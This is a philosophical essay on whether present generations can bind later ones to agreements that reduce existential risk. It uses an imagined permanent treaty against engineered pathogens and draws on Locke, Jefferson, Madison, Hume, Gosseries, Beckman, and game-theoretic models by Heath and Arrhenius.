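# Can future generations be bound to agreements that reduce existential risk?

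## What the question asks

An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition has it, is a risk of human extinction or of another event that permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom attributes most of the danger in the foreseeable future to human activity, especially to technologies that humanity has no record of surviving. He describes estimates of a 10 to 20 per cent risk this century as fairly typical among people who have examined the matter, and adds that these estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement.

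One careful century only partly protects the next from dangers that people create, because the people of the next century will have laboratories, weapons and temptations of their own. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) describes this as an intergenerational coordination problem. He notes that the large benefits people hope to gain from reducing existential risk depend on keeping it low for very long periods, and that even a few irresponsible generations can spoil the result. He asks, but does not answer, whether generations can feasibly coordinate closely around low levels of risk, and whether ethics limits the means by which people may bind later generations to those levels, given that later generations "had no direct voice in present agreements".

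Thorstad writes as a critic who argues that many leading calculations greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk, partly because they assume a degree of control over distant centuries that nobody has. But the two questions matter whether or not he is right, and their answers depend on each other. Feasibility depends on people's motives and on how far one generation can monitor or punish another. If the only methods that would work are impermissible to use on later generations, then people who act permissibly cannot achieve coordination.

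The definition of existential risk affects this second question. Thorstad's own models count only extinction, for simplicity. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why that is too narrow: a pandemic might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and an oppressive totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, and says it could result from a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. On the wider definition, then, a government strong enough to enforce safety rules for ever might itself be an existential catastrophe, even if it prevented another. Greaves also points out that an observer just after a takeover could not be sure it was permanent, and she explores definitions based on the loss of expected value. By that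 measure, a bad arrangement is worse if later people are less likely to be able to undo it.

### A permanent treaty on pathogens

Thorstad notes that many writers rank bioterrorism and laboratory leaks among the main sources of existential risk. Suppose that every state signs a treaty against making engineered pathogens that could spread across the world and kill most of the people they infect. The treaty has no end date and no exit clause, which would let a party withdraw under stated conditions. Research on these pathogens would have led to some vaccines and treatments, and the signatories give up that research for themselves and for everyone who comes after them.

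Two hundred years later, when everyone who negotiated the treaty is dead, a new disease appears. Researchers believe they could find a cure by making one of the forbidden organisms, and they think their laboratories are safe enough to try.

The case is invented, but many agreements about catastrophic risk share its structure. The ban makes nearly everyone who lives later a little safer, but it most burdens particular people at particular times, such as the patients who wait for the cure. One violation could undo the efforts of all the generations that complied. The ban also does not change other dangers, so its value to later people depends partly on how well they and others handle those dangers.

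### Obliging, constraining and shaping

"Binding" the people of that later century could mean three things. The signatories might oblige them, so that making the organism would be a breach of duty. They might constrain them, by destroying the samples and records that the work requires or by building a monitoring system that is very expensive to dismantle. Or they might shape them, through schools, ceremonies and professional training, so that they find the idea of making such an organism repugnant and never seriously consider it.

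An argument against one of these may not apply to the others. In *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, Gosseries (2021) distinguishes prescribing a rule from enforcing it. He imagines an Armenian law of 2021 that requires special commemorations of the genocide in 2115 and 2215, and a later Armenian people that abolishes the duty in 2114. He thinks one can make sense of the claim that the 2021 law still prescribed something for 2115. But the legislators of 2021 could do nothing to enforce it, and he holds that prescription without enforcement is not rule. He quotes the political theorist Beckman to similar effect: "Only the future can enforce the law on the future." On Gosseries's view, people bequeath rules to heirs they will never coexist with, and those heirs may change or ignore them.

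If this is correct, the pathogen treaty does not legally bind the researchers two centuries later unless their own contemporaries uphold it. But if the signatories destroyed the only samples and the records of how to make more, the researchers may be unable to proceed even if no law forbids it. The failure of the legal claim also does not settle what they morally ought to do. Making an organism that could kill most of humanity might wrong their neighbours and their own descendants even without a treaty, in which case their duty not to make it would not come from the signatories.

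German climate law provides a real example of constraint. In a March 2021 order that Gosseries discusses, the German Constitutional Court found that the emissions permitted until 2030 would substantially narrow the options for cutting emissions afterwards, and so endangered freedoms that the constitution protects. Those emissions would limit what people could do after 2030, whatever duties the statute imposed on them. Gosseries leaves open whether this amounts to ruling the future.

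In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) gives different answers for different senses of binding. He distinguishes making sure that later people inherit certain institutions, constraining how they use them, and claiming that they ought to regard themselves as bound as a matter of legitimacy. He accepts a duty to pass on good institutions. He allows that there may be a case for some entrenchment, or making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by requiring a supermajority. But he rejects the claim to legitimate authority. In his view, the living do not owe obedience to the dead, though they may have good reasons to follow the amendment procedures they inherit for the sake of stability.

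Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, calls constitutions double-edged because the guarantees that protect future people also restrict their generational sovereignty, meaning their power to govern themselves during their own time. The pathogen treaty similarly protects the researchers' generation from a plague that someone in an earlier century might have released, but it takes away a decision about their own medicine.

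Shaping later generations' values raises a separate difficulty. If people abhor the forbidden research, they will not feel the treaty as a burden and may never ask whether they have a duty to comply. Thorstad considers this route as well as enforcement, since he says that a solution would require instilling an unusual degree of concern for costs that fall on later generations. Someone could object that such an upbringing would be manipulative, but that objection to the method would leave any duty to comply intact.

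### Children, successors and strangers

"Later generations" includes people with very different relations to the signatories. Meijers (2018), in *Justice Between Generations*, begins by distinguishing age groups, which people move through as they get older, from birth cohorts, which they belong to for life. Agreements about long-run risk mostly concern cohorts, and the main question about any two cohorts is whether their members are ever alive at the same time.

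Children alive when the treaty comes into force have no vote on it and will live under it for longer than the people who signed it. But the signatories can ask them what they think, and within a few years they will be voters who can press for changes while many of the negotiators are still around to answer them. The next generation, unborn at the signing, will share several decades with the signatories. During that time the older people can teach, reward or penalise the younger ones, who will have some power in return, for example over how they treat the signatories in old age. People born two centuries later will have no dealings with the signatories. Anything the signatories pass on to them has to go through the generations in between, any of which may alter it or drop it.

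Remote people also raise the non-identity problem, which is that a choice that helps determine who will exist seems to leave no one worse off than they would have been. Meijers illustrates it with two cases. In the first, Ben gives dangerous toys to a friend who is about to conceive, and the toys later injure her child. He has harmed that child, who would have existed anyway and would have been better off without the toys. In the second, a society chooses between depleting its resources and saving them. Depletion would not affect living standards for 300 years, but in 400 years it would leave everyone with lives barely worth living. Over that time the choice alters who meets whom and when they have children, so it is hard to name anyone whom depletion made worse off, because nobody alive after 400 years of it would have existed under the policy of saving.

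The treaty would have similar effects. Closing a branch of research changes people's careers, and careers change where people live, whom they marry and when they conceive. A patient who dies in two hundred years for lack of a cure that the research would have produced would very probably never have been born without the treaty, so she cannot easily complain that it left her worse off. This problem gives neither side the advantage, because it also weakens complaints against refusing to sign. If the states had refused, people living two centuries later under threat from those pathogens could not easily complain of the refusal, provided that their lives were worth living.

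Meijers reports that some philosophers reply by defining harm as leaving people below a threshold, such as a minimum level of welfare. This definition does not require a comparison with a life they might otherwise have had. Others reply that one person can wrong another without harming her. Neither reply is needed for a child already alive when the agreement is signed, since her existence does not depend on the outcome.

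### What a voice would provide

Thorstad treats the lack of a direct voice as a special reason for caution. Many people would agree, but they may disagree about what the voice is for. In his 2021 paper, Gosseries assumes that people should have a prior say in the legal rules to which others subject them, as in "no taxation without representation". In the 2025 paper, he ties decision-making power to how far a decision affects people, and leaves open whether this is because of their motivation or their knowledge. A right to take part can rest on several grounds, and the harm of lacking a voice is different for each.

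Having a voice in an agreement might mean being able to consent to it, where consent is what creates the obligation. If so, people today cannot bind future generations, even on generous terms, because a good bargain does not oblige someone who never agreed to it. This is the most demanding interpretation of having a voice, and it fits ordinary politics badly, since citizens who vote against a law usually still have to obey it.

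Those outvoted citizens had influence over the terms, which is worth having even without a veto. Later people have no such influence, although they know things that the negotiators could not. If the researchers could send a message back, they would probably ask for a medical exemption with strict conditions, which might improve the treaty. The signatories therefore lose information, among other things, because they can't consult future people. They can make up for some of this loss by drafting carefully or leaving room for revision.

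People also use their voice to hold the makers of an agreement to account. Voters can remove a government that negotiated badly, so a minister who expects to face them has a reason to take care. Children alive at the signing will be able to hold the makers to account too, at least for a while. Remote generations can only condemn them after they have died, and that prospect gives most politicians little reason to take care.

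Lastly, a voice helps people resist unfair burdens. The living can take the benefits of a policy and leave its burdens to people who cannot object. Gardiner (2022), in *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, sees a serious governance gap around concern for future generations, with climate change as a clear example. The German climate order suggests that others can partly protect them. Complainants who were alive in 2021 invoked their own constitutional rights, and the judges objected to reduction burdens "unilaterally offloaded onto the future". People born after 2030 stood to benefit, although they had not consented and had no influence. The pathogen treaty looks fairer than the emissions law because its signatories also give up the research during their own lifetimes. It would be much harder to defend to later generations if it let existing laboratories continue for thirty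 years and only then banned the work.

Everyone alive today is in the same position as those later generations, living under rules made by earlier people. Gosseries gives as examples the Treaty of Rome, which European states ratified more than sixty years ago, and the Code of Justinian, a compilation of Roman law nearly fifteen centuries old. Few people living under rules that descend from either had any say in them. If an agreement had no force over people who had no say in making it, most constitutions and many treaties would lose their force, as would the ban on pathogens.

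One can accept that result, or one can say that inherited law has authority because the living can amend it, and so have a say in whether to keep it. On the second view, a treaty without an exit clause is more troubling than the Treaty of Rome, because its signatories also tried to take away that say. How much more troubling depends on whether they could succeed. Pellegrino (2025), in *Sovereignty Across Generations*, would give each generation full power to remake its constitution so long as it respects the freedom of future ones. Signatories who forbid something forever seem to breach that condition, but a later generation that lifted the ban and released a pathogen that killed everyone would breach it far more.

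## The case that no generation can bind another

In section 116 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argues that a man must keep his own promises but cannot bind his children or their descendants by any agreement. He is answering writers who held that people born under a government owe it obedience because their ancestors submitted to it. Locke says a grown son is as free as his father was, so the father can no more give away his son's liberty than a stranger's. A father may, however, leave his land on the condition that whoever takes it joins the same political community. A son who wants the estate must then accept the government too, but he does so by choosing to inherit.

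The argument is about who can make a promise for whom, so it applies however good the promise is. It counts against the pathogen treaty as much as against an oath of loyalty to a bad king. Locke's qualification does not help the signatories much, because people born after the treaty cannot refuse to inherit the world it covers the way an heir can refuse a farm.

Thomas Paine applies the same thought to a parliament in *Rights of Man* (1791), his reply to Edmund Burke. Burke had relied on a declaration of 1689 in which the English Parliament submitted itself, its heirs and its posterity for ever to William and Mary. Paine accepts that Parliament could bind itself and the people it represented, but denies that it could bind people until the end of time, because each generation must be as free to act for itself as the generations before it. He argues that old laws stay in force because living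 people have not repealed them, and he takes their failure to repeal as consent.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

In a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, tried to work out when a law stops binding. He started from a premise he supposed to be self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct, a term from Roman law, is the right to use someone else's property and take its fruits without destroying it. *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living* (Sloan, 1993) points out that Locke and Algernon Sidney had argued from the same premise a century earlier, and that it was a cliché by Jefferson's day.

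Jefferson argues that when a man dies, his land reverts to society. His widow, children or creditors may receive it, but only because society's laws give it to them, so he has no natural right to make the land or its next holders liable for his debts. If he had that right, he could use up several generations' income from the land in one lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead. Jefferson extends this conclusion to whole societies, reasoning that a group has no rights beyond the sum of its members' rights.

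Jefferson argues that one generation cannot bind another, even though heirs ordinarily pay what their parents owed. Heirs, he says, live under a society that can require them to pay, whereas no higher authority governs both generations. He compares generations to independent nations, which have only the law of nature to settle what they owe each other.

To find out how long a generation may commit itself, he first imagines people who all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they can take on debts for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for one. Real generations overlap, so he replaces the common day of death with the day by which a majority of the adults alive when a commitment is made have died. Using a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon, he calculates that a society with 23,994 births a year would have 617,703 members at any time, 348,417 of them over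 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounds to 19 years.

In a population of constant size, which Jefferson assumes, new adults have by that date replaced those who died, so half of the living adults never had a say. After that, even if everyone voted for a law when it was passed, only a minority of the people living under it voted for it. The length of the term depends on how long people live. If everyone came of age at 18 and died at 80, with equal numbers at every age, the term would be 31 years.

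Jefferson applies the rule to debts first. He imagines that Louis XV and his contemporaries borrowed from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", agreeing to pay no interest for 19 years and then 12.5 per cent a year for ever. He says the French of 1789 would owe nothing. He then argues that constitutions and laws must also expire with the people whose will created them, because the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the earth, and government deals only with persons and property. Enforcing a law for longer, he says, is "an act of force and not of right".

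Jefferson's step from debts to laws is weaker than the rest of his argument. A loan spent on a feast leaves later people poorer, while a ban on dangerous pathogens may leave them better off. Jefferson can reply that the ban still takes a decision away from the people who live with its results. But then he is objecting to the loss of control, and the feast example makes this objection seem stronger than it is for a useful law, because there later people lose money as well.

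### Madison's reply and Hume's

Madison answered in a letter of 4 February 1790, which *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner 2025) reprints at length. His objections to expiring constitutions are mainly practical. A government remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thinks useful even to the most rational government. Each revision might create new factions. And a government that survives only if people renew it might lapse. Madison has a similar worry about ordinary laws. Most property rights depend on them, so if the laws expired, people who wanted the old arrangements back would fight people who wanted new ones.

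Frequent constitutional change can be harmful, but the harm may not show that the old rules had authority. The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara imagines six successive generations that each make deep changes to the constitution, such as replacing a presidential system with a parliamentary one. He thinks such a sequence would raise doubts about the polity's legitimacy. In his 2025 paper, Gosseries accepts that it could do serious harm, but he attributes the harm to factors such as transition costs. He defends what Ferrara calls serial sovereignty, the view that each living generation may reshape the constitution it inherits. One of his reasons is that a later decision overrides an earlier one, as when a person rewrites the instructions for her own medical care. His other reason is closer to Jefferson's: decisions taken now cannot affect the dead, so the dead should have no power over those decisions.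 Gosseries also describes the opposite case, in which an unwise first generation sets up an inefficient and perhaps unfair system and every later one keeps it. He thinks neither case refutes a theory of legitimacy, because such a theory is not meant to identify the best constitution overall.

Madison has a stronger reply about debts and other commitments that a legislature cannot revoke at will. He says that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state, and that the dead made the improvements. People who benefit from those improvements owe something for them, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes the dead attached to them. Some debts also serve posterity directly, such as those taken on to defeat an invader, which spare many later generations the evils of conquest. Madison thinks the United States may have taken on its own debt chiefly for posterity's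 sake. He considers such debts fair as long as later people do not owe more than they received, but concedes that few of the burdens nations inherit would pass this test.

He also doubts that political society can do without tacit assent, which is consent inferred from the absence of open dissent. He argues that majority rule itself rests on an agreement that must originally have been unanimous. If silence could never count as consent, a majority could not bind new adults until each of them had expressly accepted majority rule. This is a problem for Jefferson because his figure of nineteen years depends on majority rule.

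The Scottish philosopher David Hume had attacked tacit consent four decades earlier, in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Hume says that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not agree to obey the captain by staying, since he would drown if he left. Hume was comparing him to poor people who could not afford to emigrate. The comparison fits a worldwide treaty even better, since a dissenter could not escape it by moving to another country.

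In the same essay Hume observes that human generations, unlike those of silkworms and butterflies, do not replace one another all at once. If they did, each new generation might set up its own government by common consent and ignore its ancestors' laws. But people die and are born every hour, so government can be stable only if newcomers fit into the existing order. Jefferson's calculation accounts for this turnover but does not remove the difficulty, because no new body of people arrives when the nineteen years are up. *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* examines a version of his proposal in which a majority must re-enact the constitution every nineteen years. Citizens who came of age between votes or were outvoted would still live under laws they had not agreed to. Someone who turned 21 the day after a vote would be almost 40 before she could take part in one.

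Hume's observation weakens the case for a fixed expiry date, but it does not give the dead any authority. It supports keeping inherited rules only to the extent that stability is valuable, which living people can judge for themselves.

### Ten renewals of the pathogen treaty

Under Jefferson's rule, the pathogen treaty would lapse nineteen years after signing, and the parties would have to renew it ten times to keep it in force for two hundred years. If each renewal had an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of all ten succeeding would be about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 90 per cent. These percentages are illustrative, and a permanent treaty can also fail, through repeal or neglect. But inertia helps to preserve a permanent treaty, whereas one that needs renewal lapses if the parties do nothing.

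Jefferson wants laws to expire unless they are renewed. He considers the reply that later people are free so long as they can repeal a law, and rejects it because assemblies represent people unequally, factions take control of them and bribery corrupts them. A majority may therefore be unable to repeal a law it hates. Madison answers that the same obstacles can prevent people from renewing a law they need.

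Which failure is worse depends on the law. If a faction blocks repeal of the treaty, some patients go without a cure that the research might have produced. If a faction in one well-equipped state blocks renewal, everyone may lose the treaty's protection. Madison's argument is therefore stronger here, though Jefferson's would be stronger if the officials who enforced the treaty had become the main danger.

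The treaty would probably also pass Madison's test of fairness at first, since the signatories accept the same restrictions as everyone else and leave behind a world with fewer deadly organisms. But unlike a debt, which is a fixed sum that people can finish paying, a ban with no end date continues indefinitely, and it might burden a generation facing a new disease more than the negotiators imagined. Madison's test would then release that generation, unless the protection it still received from the ban was worth more than the cure.

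### What a tenant owes

Jefferson's word "usufruct" may matter more for existential risk than his nineteen-year limit on laws. A tenant who holds an orchard in usufruct may sell the fruit but may not cut down the trees. If every generation holds the earth on these terms, none may ruin it for the next, and releasing a pathogen that killed most of humanity would clearly break that rule.

The researchers two centuries after the treaty would owe this duty because they too are tenants with successors, whatever the signatories had agreed. Later people can therefore have a duty to keep the risk down even though earlier people had no authority to order them to do so. The treaty would be an earlier generation's judgement about how to carry out a duty that all generations share. Later people should take that judgement seriously, especially if the negotiators had seen a disaster at first hand, but they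 may revise it. If containment has improved enough, the duty may permit work that the treaty forbids.

Jefferson only partly supports this reading. He objects to a man who would "eat up the usufruct" of several generations, which suggests some limit on what the living may consume. But he also says that the living may manage the earth and its produce "as they please, during their usufruct". He is mainly concerned with the dead taking from the living, and he does not set out a duty to conserve the earth for later generations.

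The comparison with property law also has gaps. Property held in usufruct ordinarily has an owner, who eventually gets it back and can sue a tenant who spoils it. Jefferson does not say who owns the earth, though religious writers could say that God does. If the next generation is the owner, it has no way to sue, and after an extinction there would be no next generation to receive the earth. The duty not to spoil the earth would then have to rest on what people owe to children already alive, or on some reason that does not depend on a claim by any particular successor.

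Usufruct is also hard to apply to existential risk because the harm may never happen. A tenant who stores gunpowder in the barn may still hand the barn over intact. People can call him reckless, but usufruct includes no standard for how large a chance of ruin is too large. It is also unclear whether a tenant must guard against dangers he did not create. The French Civil Code, for example, makes the holder of a usufruct responsible for ordinary upkeep and leaves major repairs to the owner. To derive a duty to defend humanity against natural pandemics or asteroids, one would have to argue that a tenant with no identifiable owner also takes on the owner's responsibilities.

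Usufruct also limits what the signatories may do. If they destroy the last samples and the research records, they use up something that later people might need for a cure. The researchers could fairly complain if the signatories could have stored the material safely.

### Whether the dead can rule at all

Locke, Paine and Jefferson hold that earlier people have no right to rule later ones. Ludvig Beckman has argued that they have no power to do so either. His remark that only future people can enforce law on the future comes from a 2013 chapter, which Gosseries quotes at greater length. In it, Beckman reasons that later people can change the laws they inherit, and that if they do not, this is presumably because they do not want to. He concludes that no law applies to future people unless they affirm it themselves, and that the idea of one people exercising legal power over a future people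 is incoherent.

In *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, Beckman (2025) argues that governing people requires de facto authority over them, which roughly means that they generally do follow one's directives. Imposing burdens on them, he argues, is neither necessary nor sufficient. He thinks such authority is unlikely ever to exist between generations, which is more cautious than his earlier claim because it does not call the idea incoherent. He is criticizing Gosseries's book *What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, which, he reports, claims that present decisions do govern future people.

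In the 2021 paper, however, Gosseries had reached the opposite view by asking how a state applies its laws abroad. French criminal law, for instance, covers some crimes committed outside France. France can punish the offender without sending police abroad if he comes home or has property in France that it can seize. The comparison of generations with nations comes from Jefferson, and Gosseries had already developed it in *Les générations, le fleuve et l’océan* (2015).

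These methods fail across generations. If someone breaks the treaty two hundred years after it is signed, the signatories and their inspectors will not be alive to arrest him or put him on trial. The signatories could deprive later people of goods that would otherwise have reached them, but this would not be punishment, because punishment has to follow an offence.

Gosseries allows for a weaker kind of enforcement, in which people remove the means of breaking a rule, though he thinks this stretches the meaning of "enforcement". He sees it in opposition to research on some forms of AI or geoengineering. Signatories who destroyed their samples would also be practising it.

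Such measures affect a generation's sovereignty differently than laws do. Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, distinguishes jurisdictional sovereignty, roughly a generation's legal authority over its own period, from effective political sovereignty, roughly its real power to decide what happens in that period. Destroying the samples would reduce a later generation's effective sovereignty but not its jurisdictional sovereignty. A pandemic that killed most people would reduce its effective sovereignty far more. Gosseries judges that most, if not all, of seventeen proposed institutions for protecting future people would probably spread effective sovereignty more fairly while restricting jurisdictional sovereignty only a little.

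An international treaty adds a complication, because living people in other countries can insist on it. Gosseries gives the example of a foreign debt taken on by a generation that has since died, whose descendants may want to disown it but whose living creditors abroad will demand payment. He describes those creditors as enforcing agents of the old contract, but he attributes the pressure to living people who choose to uphold it. The researchers' country would face similar pressure if it wanted to leave the pathogen treaty, because its neighbours would object on their own behalf to a laboratory whose leaks could kill them.

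Whether present people can rule future people affects who is entitled to a say in present decisions. On one theory of democracy, everyone subject to a rule, and nobody else, should take part in making it. If present people cannot subject future people to rules, then on this theory future people have no claim to take part even in decisions that might end humanity. Gosseries finds it odd that democratic legitimacy should matter for a rule about the colour of future ice creams but not for a decision about humanity's survival. But he also thinks that no procedure could really involve future people. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, Beckman (2023) allows that proxies might represent future people, but holds that unborn people can neither create nor amend a constitution. He concludes that justice, rather than democratic legitimacy,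 should guide long-term decisions.

### Living officials as intermediaries

Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can subject later people to law after all, if living officials act as their intermediaries. They first distinguish subjection from influence. Christopher Latham Sholes introduced the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, and it might now cost too much to replace, but people who type on it are not obeying him, because he gave no command. An employee does obey a command when her boss forbids her to use the bathroom outside set breaks. She is still subject to senior managers if they give her that order only through a line manager.

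They think a constitution can work in the same way. Its drafters try to guide later people, and later judges and police treat the text as a reason to act and can make others comply. The dead have more authority under a rigid constitution with precise rules, which judges interpret according to the drafters' intentions, than under a flexible one that judges adapt to changing values, and a revolution can end that authority altogether.

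Beckman would say that living officials can stop complying whenever they like. Magaña and González-Ricoy reply that line managers could also all refuse to comply at once, yet nobody concludes that senior managers lack authority. A law's survival also doesn't prove that people want it. Courts and businesses come to rely on established laws, which makes those laws harder to replace, and amending one may require an alliance that nobody can assemble.

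On enforcement, they accept that police officers must be alive at the same time as the people they arrest. But enforcement also needs people to define offences and set out what the police may do, and those people may be long dead. They report that Gosseries considered "intelligent time bombs", devices that could react to later events and so enforce a rule after their makers had died, but dismissed them as too far-fetched. They answer that people already do this, as when a notary carries out a dead client's will.

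Two further objections are that each generation of officials decides what counts as valid law, and that people have no legal duties before they exist. But officials may adopt a test of validity that refers back to an old constitution, and laws already in place can impose duties on people once they exist.

Both sides describe the arrangement in similar terms, and much of their dispute is about what to call it. Both accept that a law loses its force if everyone alive stops upholding it. Gosseries prefers to say that the living have confirmed an old rule, whereas Magaña and González-Ricoy say that the living are carrying out the instructions of the dead. Magaña and González-Ricoy also concede that the dead cannot discipline an unfaithful intermediary, but reply that this affects only how reliable the intermediary is. For an agreement about existential risk, reliability is most of what matters.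 Senior managers can dismiss a disobedient line manager, and living courts and heirs can hold the notary to account, but the signatories of the pathogen treaty cannot dismiss an inspector who ignores a violation two hundred years later.

Their account does show how a treaty can constrain each person in a generation without constraining the generation itself. The few researchers who want to make the forbidden organism face inspectors, funders and police who all treat the treaty as law. Enough of their contemporaries could repeal the treaty by acting together, but that possibility does not free the researchers from it.

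Magaña and González-Ricoy do not say whether officials ought to uphold what they inherit, and if Jefferson is right, the signatories' wishes cannot settle the question. An inspector may still have her own good reasons to enforce the treaty, such as the danger a leak would pose to her city.

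## The case from mutual advantage between overlapping generations

An inspector who enforces the pathogen treaty because a leak would endanger her own city is acting in her own interest. Some philosophers think all of morality can rest on such interests. They see moral rules as the terms of a mutual-advantage contract, an agreement that self-interested people would accept because each does better by keeping it than without it. If such a contract could extend across generations, later people would have a reason to keep risk down even though they had never consented and owed the dead no obedience.

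These philosophers often start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs, but both do worse if they both inform than if they both stay silent. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that rational people would escape this trap by committing to cooperate with anyone who has made the same commitment.

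This solution seems to fail between generations, for reasons Arrhenius sets out in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*. Living people gain nothing by saving for people born after their deaths, and those people cannot threaten them. The living therefore seem free to use up whatever they like. In the early eighteenth century, the essayist Joseph Addison described an old college fellow who complained that he was tired of doing things for posterity and wanted to "see Posterity do something for us".

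The philosopher Kevin Sauvé also argued that Gauthier's kind of conditional commitment could never start, because if each generation saves only if the previous ones saved, none ever will. Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997), building on a suggestion of Gauthier's.

### A chain of people who overlap

Gauthier's suggestion starts from Hume's observation that generations do not replace one another all at once. Everyone deals with some people who are older and some who are younger. When someone settles terms with her elders, she has to think about the terms she will later need from her juniors, who will have juniors of their own. Gauthier concludes that cooperation links people who never meet.

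Arrhenius illustrates this with a family. Your daughter will need care in old age, and your nephew will provide it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Knowing this, your daughter will look after you only if you set that sum aside for him. Otherwise she will keep her time and money for her own old age. If buying care would cost you more than £10,000, you lose by spending his money, even if you die before he is born.

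Heath turned the idea into a repeated game, and Arrhenius published a simpler version in 1999. People live for eighty years and one person is born every twenty years, so four people are alive in each twenty-year round. In each round, everyone chooses whether to cooperate, for instance by working in a shared cornfield. If *x* people cooperate, each of them gets 2*x* and anyone who defects gets 2*x* + 3, so everyone gets 3 if nobody cooperates.

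A person always gains 1 in the current round by defecting. For example, if two others are cooperating, she gets 6 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. The players therefore need a way to punish defection in later rounds. They adopt a trigger strategy, in which they cooperate until someone defects and then withdraw cooperation for good. The exception is people in their last round, who may defect without triggering this because nobody could punish them afterwards.

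If everyone follows this strategy, three people cooperate in every round, and each person gets 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27 over her lifetime. Someone who defects in her first round gets 7, and then 3 in each of her other rounds, for a total of 16. Waiting until her third round does not help, because she then gets 7 + 3 over the rest of her life instead of 6 + 9. The threat is also credible, because once everyone else has stopped cooperating, a person gets 3 by stopping too but only 2 by carrying on alone.

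Arrhenius then adds a fertiliser that the people alive in round 1 can use to raise the return on cooperation to 3*x* for that round. It ruins the soil for ever from round 5, when they will all be dead. Heath argues that they would still lose by using it. If they did, nobody would have a reason to cooperate in round 4, because there would be nothing to gain in round 5. People in round 3 would foresee this and have no reason to cooperate either. By the same reasoning, called backward induction, nobody would cooperate in round 1, and everyone would get 3.

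Heath concludes that every generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones. He also points out that his argument avoids the non-identity problem. The people in round 1 refrain from ruining the soil because they would lose the benefits of cooperation themselves if they ruined it, so nobody needs to show that doing so would harm or wrong anyone in round 5.

### What self-interest would still allow

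Arrhenius doubts that backward induction can support this conclusion. It requires people to be extremely rational and to be sure that everyone else is too. It also gives absurd results in other cases. For example, a professor announces a surprise exam next week. Her students reason that it cannot be on Friday, since by Friday morning they would expect it, and then rule out Thursday and every earlier day in the same way. But the exam takes place and surprises them.

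Even if backward induction works, Arrhenius shows that selfish people could do a lot of damage. Suppose the fertiliser ruins the soil only in round 5, and the soil then recovers. The youngest person in round 4 can now expect 22 over her lifetime by cooperating whenever there is something to gain, and at most 14 by defecting at once. So she cooperates, the chain holds, and the people in round 1 keep their extra corn. The people in round 6 could do the same. In the four-person game, people can get away with damage that lasts for up to two rounds. In Heath's own version, with eight generations alive together, they can get away with up to six rounds.

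They could also leave permanent damage, provided that cooperation still yielded slightly more than 3. Later people would have a miserable harvest but would do even worse if they refused to work. Heath accepts that self-interest alone does not rule out such outcomes, and proposes using a hypothetical bargain to choose among the outcomes it allows, roughly by dividing the gains equally between earlier and later people. Arrhenius answers that the conclusion would then depend entirely on the bargain. If people already had a reason to accept its terms, they would not need the argument from self-interest.

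The force of these objections depends on the kind of catastrophe. Arrhenius's objection about temporary damage does not apply to extinction, which is permanent, and Heath's argument is strongest when extinction is foreseen. But existential risk also includes permanent poverty or oppression. Survivors who could never rebuild an advanced civilisation might still gain a little by working together, in which case the threat of withdrawn cooperation would not deter earlier people from causing that condition.

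In one of Arrhenius's variants, the fertiliser lowers the return on cooperation to 1 and the return without it to 0, so later people must cooperate to survive. A generation that filled the world with deadly pathogens that needed constant guarding would put its successors in a similar position. The successors would have an excellent reason to keep guarding the pathogens, but their compliance would not show that anyone had treated them fairly.

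The date of an existential catastrophe is also rarely known in advance. Heath notes that his model can allow for uncertainty about when the game will end, which makes it more realistic but weakens its protection. Suppose that in Arrhenius's game humanity has only a one in four chance of surviving from each round to the next, and that nobody gets anything after a catastrophe. The youngest player can still expect slightly more from following the trigger strategy than from defecting (a total of about 8.02 against 7.98), and the middle two can expect clearly more. Yet humanity would have only about a one in a thousand chance of lasting a century. People would still want to avoid dangers to their own lives, but a danger that began after their deaths could be enormous without ending cooperation between generations.

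### A pension with an uncertain future

A smaller example shows how cooperation depends on survival. Each generation gives up 3 units of welfare to care for the old while it is young, and gains 4 units from the care it receives when it is old. The old gain more than the young give up because old people can do less for themselves. Anyone who refuses to provide care receives none later. If *p* is the probability that successors will exist and comply, the expected net gain from providing care is 4*p* − 3, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 3/4.

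That probability is the chance that successors will exist multiplied by the chance that they will pay if they do. If successors are 90 per cent likely to exist, the chance that they will pay if they do must be at least 83 per cent. If they are 80 per cent likely to exist, it must be about 94 per cent. If they are less than 75 per cent likely to exist, the pension would not be worth paying for even if any successors were certain to pay.

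Suppose everyone knows that the tenth generation will be the last. Its members would pay 3 and receive nothing, so they refuse to pay. The ninth generation foresees this and refuses too, and so does every generation back to the first. The pension therefore never starts, even though it would have left the first nine generations better off.

A dangerous period can have the same effect as a known end. If everyone expects the seventh generation to have only a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another, they also expect it to refuse to pay. The sixth generation will then refuse too, and the pension collapses at once, long before the danger arrives. Living people would therefore gain from making that period safer, but only until the chance reaches 75 per cent, and they would spend no more on this than the pension is worth to them.

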